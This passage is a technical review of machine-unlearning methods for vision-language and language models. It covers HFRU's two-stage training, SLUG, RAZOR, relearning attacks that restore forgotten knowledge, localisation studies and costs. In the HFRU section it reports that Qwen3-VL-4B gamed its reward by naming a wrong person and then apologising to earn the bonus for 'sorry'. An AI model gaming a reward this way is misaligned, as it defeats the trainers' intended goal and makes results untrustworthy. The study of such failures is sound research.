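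Gradient ascent gave very different results in the HFRU paper and in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, although the same team ran it on the same model and people. In the HFRU paper, the unlearned model could not name the person in any photo, but it still answered "yes" for 95% of the people to forget and 97% of the others. In the comparison, the unlearned model almost never answered "yes". General utility was 59.87 in the HFRU paper and 46.60 in the comparison. The method is evidently so sensitive to its settings that a single run is weak evidence of how well it works.

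The yes-or-no question isn't always the harder test, either. WGA's model named the people to forget in 60% of the photos but answered "yes" for only 23%. The toy model can't explain this, so the two kinds of question must depend partly on different things.

HFRU's result is harder to dismiss, because its model answered "yes" for 4% of the forget-set photos and 99% of the retain-set photos. A method that trains the language model could teach it to answer "no" whenever the question mentions Ferguson. HFRU can't have done this, since it trained only the vision encoder, which never receives the question. The encoder's output for the photos must therefore have changed.

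### How HFRU trains the vision encoder

In *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that unlearning methods that train the language model mostly suppress words and leave the visual concept in place. Their method, HFRU, therefore freezes the language model and changes the vision encoder in two stages.

The first stage is ordinary training on wrong labels. Jia and colleagues replaced the names of the people to forget with names from the retain set, so a photo of Ferguson might be labelled Arsène Wenger. They also included retain-set photos with the answers the model already gave. The training weakens the link between Ferguson's face and his name, but it also teaches the model to misidentify people. After this stage, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave a definite wrong name for 86.67% of the forget-set photos.

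The second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own answers and penalises others. For each photo and question, the model writes five answers. An answer $y$ about a person to forget earns

$$R_{\text{forget}}(y) = -\lambda_1\,n(y) + \lambda_2\,s(y)$$

where $n(y)$ counts how often the forbidden name appears and $s(y)$ is 1 if the answer contains a suitable general term and 0 otherwise. For objects, the general term is a broader category, such as "animal" for a dog. Faces have no obvious equivalent, so the rewarded word is "sorry". The settings for faces were $\lambda_1 = 0.6$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$. An answer about a person to retain earns 1 if it contains the right name and 0 if not.

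HFRU then compares the five answers with one another. It subtracts their mean reward $\mu$ from each reward and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A$ more likely and answers with a negative $A$ less likely. A KL term limits how far the model drifts from a reference model.

Suppose two of the five answers about a photo name Ferguson, two name Wenger and one is an apology. The rewards are −0.6, −0.6, 0, 0 and 0.5, with a mean of −0.14 and a standard deviation of about 0.42. Naming Ferguson gets $A = -1.10$ and the apology gets 1.53. Naming Wenger gets 0.34, so at first training encourages the false identification too. Once the model stops naming Ferguson, four answers might name Wenger and one might apologise. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, so naming Wenger gets −0.5 and the apology gets 2. Without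 the reward for "sorry", all five answers would earn zero and nothing would push the model away from naming Wenger.

When Jia and colleagues removed this reward, the model gave a definite wrong name for 99.67% of the forget-set photos, compared with 1.34% with the full reward. The vanilla model also usually gives no definite name when it fails to recognise one of these faces, so an apology is fairly close to its normal response to unfamiliar faces.

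Jia and colleagues also give a proof that the extra reward reduces false identifications. In theory, this kind of training ends with answers distributed as

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL term. With $\beta = 0.01$, a reward of 0.5 multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{50}$, so apologies crowd out everything else. The proof assumes that a false identification never contains the rewarded word, and one of their own experiments breaks that assumption. Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model, learned to name a wrong person and then apologise for the mistake, which earned the reward. To prevent this, they trained its whole network on refusals in the first stage, so HFRU was not an encoder-only method in that experiment.

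### What HFRU's own tests add

Both stages matter on yes-or-no questions. These results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B come from the HFRU paper and differ slightly from those in the later comparison.

| Version | Naming, forgetting | Naming, retention | Yes-or-no, forgetting | Yes-or-no, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model | 22.33 | 80.57 | 1.33 | 99.29 |
| Wrong labels only | 99.67 | 90.71 | 91.67 | 75.14 |
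| Reinforcement learning only | 99.67 | 99.43 | 50.33 | 99.86 |
| Both stages | 99.67 | 99.71 | 96.33 | 99.29 |
| Both, without the penalty for the name | 99.67 | 99.57 | 51.00 | 99.71 |
| Both, without the retain reward | 99.33 | 80.57 | 93.33 | 85.43 |

The version trained with reinforcement learning alone left the language model unchanged, yet it did worse on yes-or-no questions than MMUnlearner did in the later comparison, so training only the encoder is not enough to pass the test. It does seem to help, because yes-or-no forgetting dropped sharply when Jia and colleagues trained the full model with the same two stages.

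The last row shows why HFRU's retention is higher than the vanilla model's. Without the reward for naming the retained people, retention was 80.57%, the same as the vanilla model's. The rise to 99.71% comes from extra practice on seven names, much like the suspicious rise on the retain set in the MIP-Editor paper. It is not evidence about the thousands of other people the model can recognise, whom neither paper tested.

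HFRU also worked on objects. In one experiment, the model had to forget dogs and elephants after training on photos, paintings and cartoons. On sketches, a style absent from its training, it avoided the forgotten words in 99.47% of its descriptions and still mentioned the right subject for 95.12% of the other images.

To examine more directly what Qwen's internal vectors represent, Jia and colleagues trained a small network to translate them into a form that an image generator can use. The reconstructed pictures still resembled the forgotten targets after most other methods but not after HFRU. They trained the translator on the original model, which weakens this evidence. The translator could fail on HFRU's vectors simply because they have moved, even if they still contain the same information.

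The method needs a list of names and synonyms, question templates and a suitable general term for each use. Training on the faces took about seven hours on four 80 GB graphics cards. Jia and colleagues give no error bars, because repeating the reinforcement learning would have taken too much computing. Another reinforcement-learning method, *ASRU* (2026), also takes answer quality into account, to avoid false statements and rigid refusals.

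### RAZOR, a weaker method on the same encoder

RAZOR, which extends SLUG from one layer to several, also edits the vision encoder here, but with much weaker results than HFRU. After RAZOR, the model no longer named the person in 94% of the forget-set photos, but it also named the seven retained people only half as often as before. On yes-or-no questions, it still answered "yes" for 93% of the people to forget.

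These results look very different from those Ranjan and colleagues published for LLaVA-1.6. Their edits lowered recognition of the target celebrity from 97.25% to about 2% on average, while the model's MMBench score fell by less than a point. But they reported no accuracy for other celebrities in that experiment, only an example, and they did not use yes-or-no questions. The two weaknesses found on Qwen2.5-VL could therefore have gone unnoticed on LLaVA.

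The claim that RAZOR beats SLUG on LLaVA-1.6 is also unreliable. For seven of the ten celebrities, the SLUG scores match, after rounding, those that Cai and colleagues published for LLaVA-1.5, an older model. They probably come from that paper, which would mean the comparison is between two different models. The claimed difference in recognition is less than one percentage point anyway.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

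Lin and colleagues then retrained each unlearned model on varying amounts of the forget data. Retraining on 1% of the data was enough to undo SLUG's forgetting. Its score on the naming question fell from 95.67% to 13.00%, below the vanilla model's 22.67%, and RAZOR's fell from 94.00% to 21.67%.

MMUnlearner was much more stable and still scored 100% after training on 10% of the data. In the full results, its score on the original question had already dropped to 54.67% at 25% of the data, and it was 15.67% at 50%. Lin and colleagues nevertheless write that its forgetting degraded significantly only at 50% for the original question and 75% for the paraphrase.

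HFRU kept a score between 84% and 92% on the naming question with up to 10% of the data, then fell to 3.33% at 25%. Its yes-or-no score was more fragile. Training on 1% of the data lowered it from 96.00% to 38.67%, although the model had relearned hardly any of the names. The link between face and name must have been easy to restore in part, which is hard to square with the claim that HFRU removes the visual concept itself. MMUnlearner's yes-or-no score also fell, from 59.00% to 25.00%. (A growing habit of answering "yes" could explain some of this.)

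The tests lack an important control, a model that never knew these people. A quarter of the forget data is about 300 photos, which might be enough to teach any model three new faces. The drops at 25% and above could therefore come from new learning rather than the return of hidden knowledge. That explanation is much less plausible for SLUG, whose forgetting was reversed by about a dozen photos.

A method can also score well on forgetting without forgetting selectively. Gradient ascent and NPO both scored above 99% on the naming question after training on 10% of the data, but their models could not name the people they were supposed to remember either.

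Vague background hints in the question had a smaller effect. They lowered SLUG's forgetting from 95.67% to 67.33% and RAZOR's from 94.00% to 85.00%, but left MMUnlearner and HFRU unchanged. The hints also raised the vanilla model's recognition from 77% to 90%, so part of their effect may have come from helping the models guess. Pairing the same hints with photos of other people would have shown how large that part was.

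Training on unrelated pictures of animals and everyday objects did not bring the names back, but it did damage retention. After the longest version of this training, the share of retain-set photos named correctly had fallen from 86.86% to 34.29% for MMUnlearner and from 99.14% to 45.71% for HFRU. This is probably ordinary forgetting from narrow training rather than a weakness created by unlearning, because SatImp, a loss-based method that had barely changed the model's ability to name the people to forget, also fell from 98.43% to 59.29%. Ordinary forgetting probably explains the higher forgetting scores after this training too, since a model that is losing names in general will also lose the three it was meant to forget.

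### Why SLUG did well on LLaVA and badly here

In tests by Cai and colleagues, SLUG made LLaVA-1.5 forget celebrities almost completely, with only moderate damage to its general utility. But on Qwen2.5-VL, it cut the average general utility score from 59.92 to 26.28. Two of the four benchmarks in that average consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, so guessing alone would account for some of the remaining points.

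The contrast may come partly from what each study measured. Cai and colleagues did not measure how well the edited LLaVA recognised other celebrities, so their edits could also have caused some of this damage to retention. The loss of general utility is new, however, and needs another explanation.

The most likely cause is that Qwen2.5-VL comes without a text encoder matched to its vision encoder, which SLUG's forget loss needs. CLIP supplies one for LLaVA-1.5. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues explain how they computed SLUG's gradient without one, so what follows is inference.

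They could have borrowed a text encoder from another model, but its embeddings would have no learned relation to Qwen's image embeddings, so the gradient would carry little information about who is in the photo. Or they could have passed the gradient of the language model's own loss on the name back to the vision encoder. SLUG would then become a single step of gradient ascent, which can damage naming in general. Either substitute could also lead SLUG to choose the wrong layer, and in CLIP that alone was enough to cause damage on this scale.

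Other results from the HFRU paper point to a systematic problem. Jia and colleagues ran SLUG on two Qwen models, with faces and with objects, and general utility ended between 26 and 29 in all four cases. The three celebrities therefore can't be the reason. (SLUG's score for Qwen2.5-VL and faces is the same in both papers to two decimal places, so the later comparison probably reused the same edited model and doesn't count as a second attempt.)

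The relearning test also suggests that SLUG disrupted something the model uses to name anyone, instead of removing three people. After training on 1% of the forget data, SLUG's model could name the seven retained people in 82.00% of the photos, up from 21.29%. None of the new photos showed them, so their identities must have survived the edit. Paraphrasing the question also raised retention, but only to 49.00%.

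The number of targets could have made this worse. Cai and colleagues removed one celebrity at a time from LLaVA, while the Qwen test targeted three at once. RAZOR kept general utility at 58.83 with the same three targets, perhaps because its update includes the retain gradient. Running SLUG on LLaVA-1.5 with the same ten celebrities would show whether the model or the implementation caused the problem.

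## Does finding the right neurons or weights matter?

MANU, MIP-Editor, MMUnlearner and SLUG all rest on the assumption that knowledge sits in identifiable parts of the network, and that changing only those parts removes it with less damage than changing the whole network. For this to hold, localisation has to find parts that the model uses when it answers. Changing those parts has to remove more of the target knowledge, or do less damage, than changing an equally large set of other parts. The knowledge also has to stay gone when someone trains the model further.

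Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. MIP-Editor's ranking found neurons that the model needs to answer at all, but the paper doesn't compare them with randomly chosen neurons. Updating the layer SLUG selected did far less harm than updating a random one, yet a single update to the whole network did almost as well. In relearning tests, SLUG's unlearning was reversed immediately, while MMUnlearner's lasted much longer. Researchers have examined the assumption more directly in text-only language models.

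### Edits that work in the wrong layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether editing a fact works better in the layers that hold it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward blocks from the clean run into the noisy one and see how much of the probability returns:

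$$\text{Tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the copied outputs bring the probability back to 0.47, the effect is $0.469/0.922 \approx 0.51$, and those layers carry about half the information.

They then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one feed-forward matrix, to make the model give a false answer. They tried this at nine layers and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the false answer. Edits generally did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

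The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of that variance probably comes from the last layer's failures, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely. In those experiments, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2%.

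One suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the information passing through the model, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer added.

An override is enough for editing but may not be for unlearning, because the layer that originally supplied Clara's profession could still supply it if someone removed the override. The result therefore weakens the claim that localised edits work better, but it also means that you can't tell from a model's answers whether an edit reached the right place. The study tested only short English statements on models that are small by current standards, and it located knowledge by layer, not by neuron or weight.

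### Knowledge planted in known weights

Researchers have since asked the same question about unlearning. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) as showing that successful unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localisation selects. It also cites a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, in which the neurons that localisation selected were mostly shared between memorised texts.

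Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so studies like these can't directly check whether they found the right place. Comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go. They trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set.

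Their precision score is the probability that unlearning changed a random weight that holds forget-set data more than a random weight that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. They tested three existing methods. SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no reference model, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex restrict their changes to selected layers or modules. A fourth method, the oracle, applied gradient difference only to the weights that held forget-set data.

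When the smaller model was made to unlearn email addresses, SimNPO forgot nearly as well as the oracle, but its precision was only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the oracle. The oracle also kept more of the retain set. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which locate the weights to change, were no more precise than SimNPO and forgot less. Boglioni and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on other people's data and prompted them 200 times for each person in the forget set. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked the most addresses, followed by SimNPO and then the oracle.

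This is the strongest evidence that accurate localisation could be useful, but it is a best case. The forget set and the retain set occupy separate weights by design, which may not be true of Clara and the other 499 people in MLLMU-Bench. The questions in the two sets also covered different kinds of information, because some methods had struggled when both sets contained the same kind. The oracle differs from SimNPO in its loss as well as its mask. Running gradient difference on a random mask of the same size would isolate the benefit of choosing the right weights, but the four methods compared don't include that run.

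The experiment's design also partly explains the poor results of the methods that locate weights before editing them. The planted weights are scattered evenly through the network, so AlphaEdit and MemFlex had no right layer or module to find, and their precision was no better inside the components they selected. Both had also produced less forgetting before the further training, which would raise their leakage afterwards regardless of which weights they edited. The ranking also varied with the kind of data. SimNPO matched the oracle's resistance to the attack for phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model.

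### Whether the knowledge is gone or only blocked

Other tests of text-only models suggest that much apparent forgetting is superficial. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models to which others had applied unlearning methods using cybersecurity texts. They concluded that most of these methods hid the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

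The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, reports that some unlearned models scored close to guessing when they had to choose an answer by its letter. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each option. By this measure, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. In several models, reversing the change in a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought some of the answers back.

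That last result shows that the most useful neurons to change in unlearning need not be the ones that hold the knowledge. A small set of neurons can block an answer that the rest of the network still computes, so finding those neurons doesn't locate the knowledge itself. Multiple-choice accuracy, the main score on MLLMU-Bench, can't distinguish a blocked answer from a missing one.

Further training gives similar results. According to 凤凰网, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on these returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that changed questions and strategic prompts can also expose information that a model appears to have forgotten in standard tests.

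There is much less evidence on whether knowledge returns after pruning, because Lin and colleagues did not include MANU or MIP-Editor in their relearning tests. A pruned neuron contributes nothing until training changes it, but the remaining neurons could take over its function during training.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests why location could affect durability even if it hardly affects the immediate result. The paper distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the later parts that turn it into an answer. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, it finds the lookup layers by training simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations. Tracing methods select parts by their effect on the output, so they can pick the later parts. An edit there might stop the model from answering "basketball" while its activations still encode the sport, and another prompt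 could extract it. The paper hypothesizes that editing the lookup layers prevents this because the sport never enters the activations.

For a photo of Clara, the same reasoning would favour changing the parts of the model that retrieve her profession after it recognises her. It also suggests testing whether a classifier can still predict her profession from the model's activations, which is a stricter test than accuracy.

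### Separating shared weights in Forget-It-All

Even correctly located neurons or weights may also support other knowledge. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, try to identify these shared units in Stable Diffusion before pruning. They call the units they prune neurons, but each is a single weight.

For the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$, their score is

$$U_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert\,\left|\cos(X_j, Y_i)\right|$$

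where $X_j$ contains the input's activations across the image and $Y_i$ the output's. The first two factors measure the size of the signal. The cosine lowers the score of a strong signal that has little to do with the output.

They calculate this score for prompts with the target, such as "a golf ball on the table", and for prompts without it, such as "a table". The difference gives the weight's sensitivity to the concept:

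$$S_{ij} = \max(0,\ \mu_c - \mu_b - \sigma_b)$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the average scores with and without the concept, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation without it. A weight that averages 0.9 with golf balls and 0.4 without them, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a sensitivity of 0.3. A weight that averages 0.9 and 0.8 with the same standard deviation has a sensitivity of zero, because it scores nearly as high when the model draws the table without golf balls.

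The generator builds an image in 50 steps, so the method combines each weight's average sensitivity over those steps with the share of steps in which it ranks near the top of its layer. It selects weights that rank highly both among the connections to the same output and in the whole layer.

This produces one mask per concept. A weight that appears in many masks probably serves a general purpose, so the method keeps it. To remove $C$ concepts, it prunes weights that appear in at least one mask but fewer than $\lceil \alpha C\rceil$. For ten concepts and $\alpha = 0.6$, it prunes weights that appear in one to five masks.

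Deng and colleagues tested the rule by removing ten types of object at once. Accuracy in the table is how often a classifier recognised the forgotten object in the generated images. The CLIP score, which was 31.42 before pruning, measures how well images match ordinary captions.

| Weights spared, out of 207,571 selected | Accuracy on forgotten objects | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 28.32 |
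| 127 ($\alpha = 0.8$) | 1.7% | 29.12 |
| 1,348 ($\alpha = 0.6$) | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| 6,014 ($\alpha = 0.4$) | 5.2% | 29.78 |

Sparing 127 weights recovered about a quarter of the lost image quality and hardly affected forgetting. A few weights evidently have a strong effect on everything the generator draws. It is less clear whether this is because several concepts share them. The score favours large weights with strong inputs, which may appear in many masks for that reason alone. Sparing the 127 largest selected weights would be a useful comparison.

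The second ablation varied which matrices were pruned. Self-attention moves information between parts of the image, and cross-attention brings in information from the prompt. Their key matrices help determine where each image position draws information from, and their value matrices determine what it receives.

| Matrix pruned | Accuracy on forgotten objects | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, into the neurons | 7.0% | 27.82 |
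| Feed-forward, out of the neurons | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| Cross-attention keys | 38.9% | 29.74 |
| Cross-attention values | 73.4% | 30.83 |
| Self-attention keys | 78.4% | 30.72 |
| Self-attention values | 80.8% | 30.91 |

Pruning the outgoing feed-forward matrix made the model forget the most, and it did less damage than pruning the incoming one. This fits the common view that feed-forward blocks store much of a model's knowledge. Deng and colleagues write that pruning attention either failed to remove the concepts or severely damaged the images. The CLIP scores show only the failure to remove them, since the scores stayed higher after pruning any of the four attention matrices than after pruning the feed-forward ones. Pruning attention at a higher rate might have made the model forget more, but the table can't show how much damage that would have done.

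The granularity of the ranking mattered less. Ranking weights both within each output and across the layer left an accuracy of 1.9%, compared with 2.4% for ranking only within each output and 2.8% for ranking only across the layer. This is odd because the combined rule prunes only the weights that both rankings select. At the same thresholds, it would prune fewer weights than either ranking alone, yet it led to slightly more forgetting and a slightly larger drop in the CLIP score.

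None of the three ablations prunes an equal number of random weights. When Forget-It-All and ConceptPrune, an earlier pruning method, were each used to remove five types of object, they forgot them almost equally well. On five other types they were meant to keep, accuracy was 76.7% with Forget-It-All and 52.4% with ConceptPrune. The original generator averaged about 94% on those five, so Forget-It-All still did considerable damage.

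One reason may be that the method checks for shared weights only among the concepts it removes. If chain saws are on the removal list but parachutes are not, a weight that helps to draw both appears in only one mask, so the method prunes it. The rule also fails for a single target, because with $C = 1$ the threshold is 1, so every selected weight counts as shared and the method prunes nothing. Clara's request would need a comparison with people to retain, as in MANU and MMUnlearner.

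Deng and colleagues tested robustness with attacks on the generator, but not with further training. The strongest attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, still succeeded 61.7% of the time against their method, the lowest rate among the six unlearning methods they compared.

### Whether a neuron has one job

Pruning whole neurons requires a stronger assumption than pruning weights, because it removes everything a neuron does. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. If that is right, pruning a neuron that responds to Clara could also remove something unrelated to people, and testing on a retain set of other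 biographies wouldn't reveal the damage.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The shares depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single function.

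The essay has drawn strong criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Other work supports studying neurons, however. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into simpler features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they activate.

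If Cammarata is right, pruning should cause fewer arbitrary side effects, but it would still affect related concepts. The essay describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Pruning it could therefore damage what the model knows about those people. Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller image models cover broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. A person who appears only in the fine-tuning data is unlikely to have a dedicated neuron, so Clara's profile probably depends on neurons for things like software, Munich and parrots.

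A neuron that adds a single concept to the model's output can still contribute to several facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, so pruning it to remove the first fact could also weaken the second.

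They also confirmed that each fact is spread across many neurons. 凤凰网 reports that for 15 of 18 facts, removing the fact took between 44 and 273 neurons. If facts about invented people are spread as widely, forgetting 25 profiles would involve thousands of neurons, unless the facts share many of them. Sharing would make it harder to remove one person and keep the others.

Larger models may need even wider edits. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons must stay active per token in 23 open models to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

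This work also points to a weakness in the scores that MANU and Pochinkov and Schoots use to choose neurons. The scores measure how strongly a neuron activates, but not what its outgoing weights add to the answer. A neuron that activates strongly on Clara's portrait might add her profession, or something that every answer about a person needs. Scoring neurons by what they add would separate these cases, and pruning by that score could be compared with MANU and with pruning an equal number of random neurons.

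## What each method costs, damages and needs when the model changes

Even if localisation adds little forgetting, a method that uses it could be worthwhile because it runs on cheaper hardware or is easier to undo. The table compares the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its language model has 32 layers, each with 11,008 feed-forward neurons and a hidden width of 4,096, and its vision encoder has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. The memory figures are estimates that exclude the activations held while the model processes a batch.

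| | Loss-based | MANU | MIP-Editor | MMUnlearner | SLUG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Forget set, usually also retain set | Both sets, with and without images | Both sets, with and without images | Both sets, plus text facts about the people to forget | Captioned photos of the person, general captioned images, test photos |
| Access | Outputs and gradients | Activations and weights of every neuron | The same, plus gradients and layer order | A gradient for every weight | Named matrices and a matching text encoder |
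| Passes over the data | Several, with gradients | One, without gradients | Up to millions per question, then training | One for scores, then training | One for gradients, then about ten tests per candidate layer |
| Memory | 112 GB, or about 14 GB with adapters | About 14 GB | About 14 GB | About 119 GB | About 16 GB |
| Settings to tune | Learning rate, epochs, weight of retain term | Pruning rate, activity threshold | Neurons per layer, misdirection layer and strength, learning rate | Mask threshold, learning rate, epochs | Step size, which a search sets |
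| Typical side effect | Errors about other people, broken sentences | Little forgetting in reruns, wide damage at high pruning rates | Accuracy below chance, wrong image descriptions | Some loss of text facts | Worse recognition of other celebrities |
| Undoing the edit | Remove the adapter, or restore 14 GB | Restore about 173 MB | Restore the path neurons | Restore 14 GB | Restore about 8 MB |

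Garbled output is an easier side effect to spot than a fluent answer that gives the wrong profession. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* gives examples of garbled output from Qwen2.5-VL. After gradient difference, the model answered a question about a retained person's university with fragments of code. After NPO, it described a retained photo with a long string of repeated syllables. After MIP-Editor, its caption for the same photo was nearly right, but it misspelled the word "PRIDE" in the picture as "PZZRIDE".

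### Memory

Training every weight with the Adam optimiser in full precision takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the weight, its gradient and Adam's two running averages take four bytes each. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 112 GB, which doesn't fit on an 80 GB graphics card.

Adapters need much less memory. If a developer adds LoRA adapters of rank 16 to the four attention matrices in each layer of the language model, they contain 16.8 million weights and take 0.27 GB with Adam. The frozen model takes 14 GB at 16 bits, so the total is about 14.3 GB.

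KL minimisation and NPO also compare the model with a second one, which would take another 14 GB of memory. The developer can avoid this by running the second model before training and saving its predictions. NPO needs only one probability per forget-set answer. KL minimisation needs a probability for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which takes 64 KB at every position. For 6,650 answers of 15 tokens each, that comes to 6.4 GB on disk.

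MMUnlearner can't use adapters in the ordinary way, because an adapter changes a whole matrix and the mask has to freeze single weights inside it. Huo and colleagues ran their experiments in full precision on a cluster of A800 cards. At that precision, the weights, one gradient and the two arrays of scores take 28 GB each, or 112 GB in total, unless the developer moves some of them off the card. The developer can delete the scores after computing the mask, but training with Adam then takes 112 GB again, plus 7 GB if the mask uses a byte per weight.

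MANU's scores take far less memory. For each neuron, it keeps three running totals (the absolute activations, their squares and the number above the threshold) for each combination of forget or retain set and image or text format, which comes to about 22 MB for 450,560 neurons. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a server with three 48 GB cards, but one should be enough for MANU itself. SLUG needs gradients only for the vision encoder, which has about 300 million weights, so its two gradients take 2.4 GB on top of the model.

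### Time

Suppose that processing one example with gradients takes a tenth of a second. Real times vary with hardware and example length, but a single figure makes the methods easier to compare. MLLMU-Bench has 500 invented people and, by Huo and colleagues' count, 14 questions per person, which makes 7,000 questions. MMUnlearner would take about 12 minutes to compute its scores, followed by two epochs of training. MANU would take about four minutes, because running a model without gradients needs roughly a third of the computation.

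MIP-Editor's path search is far slower if it tests every neuron separately. With 20 interpolation steps, the language model alone needs

$$352{,}256 \times 20 \approx 7.0 \text{ million passes}$$

for one question, or about eight days. The vision encoder adds two million passes. The cost formula in the MIP-Editor paper also multiplies by the number of layers, which would give 273 million for both branches. That is probably too high, since one backward pass already provides the gradients for all the neurons on the path.

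It would be faster to turn up all the neurons in a layer together and read their gradients from the same pass. The language model would then need $32 \times 20 = 640$ passes per question, which would take about a minute. The scores would differ somewhat from the published ones, because the published method turns up each candidate together with only the neurons already on the path.

SLUG computes its gradients once, from fewer than 14,000 images. Training CLIP from scratch took 32 epochs on roughly 400 million images, or 12.8 billion examples. On LLaVA, Cai and colleagues then tested each step size on only ten photos of the person. Trying ten step sizes therefore requires 100 answers per candidate layer. The test is weak, because a model that still recognised the person in a quarter of photos would have a 6% chance of recognising them in none of the ten.

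Retraining also takes little compute on the invented-person benchmarks. Huo and colleagues trained their vanilla models for four epochs, starting from a public model. Repeating this with 475 people instead of 500 would take 26,600 passes, or about 44 minutes at the assumed speed. A developer who added personal data by fine-tuning is therefore usually better off repeating the fine-tuning without it. Unlearning is more useful when the data were part of the original training, as with celebrities.

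### Reversible edits and the duty to delete

Undoing an edit requires a copy of the original weights that it changed. Each neuron in LLaVA's language model has 12,288 weights, in two incoming rows and one outgoing column. Pruning 2% of these neurons removes about 7,045, and their original weights take up 173 MB at 16 bits. MANU also ranks neurons in the vision encoder, which are smaller, so the actual size of the copy depends on where the pruned neurons are. The matrix that SLUG changed in LLaVA takes up about 8 MB. MMUnlearner's retain loss can change every weight, so undoing its edit requires a copy of the whole model.

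Sarwar and colleagues list easy reversal as one advantage of editing weights without training. Reversal is useful when an edit causes unexpected damage or a company changes its content policy. It is a problem for deletion requests, because anyone who has the pruned model and the 173 MB file can rebuild the vanilla model exactly. The company therefore still holds whatever information about Clara the vanilla model contained.

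The GDPR doesn't say how its right to erasure applies to neural network weights, so the answer depends on regulators and courts. But a company would struggle to argue that it has deleted Clara's data if it can restore them by copying a file. A reasonable policy is to keep the backup of the original model under restricted access while testing the edited one, then destroy it. A separate adapter that suppresses answers about Clara has the same problem, because removing it restores the original model. Merging the adapter into the weights and deleting the separate file prevents this, provided no copy of the original model remains.

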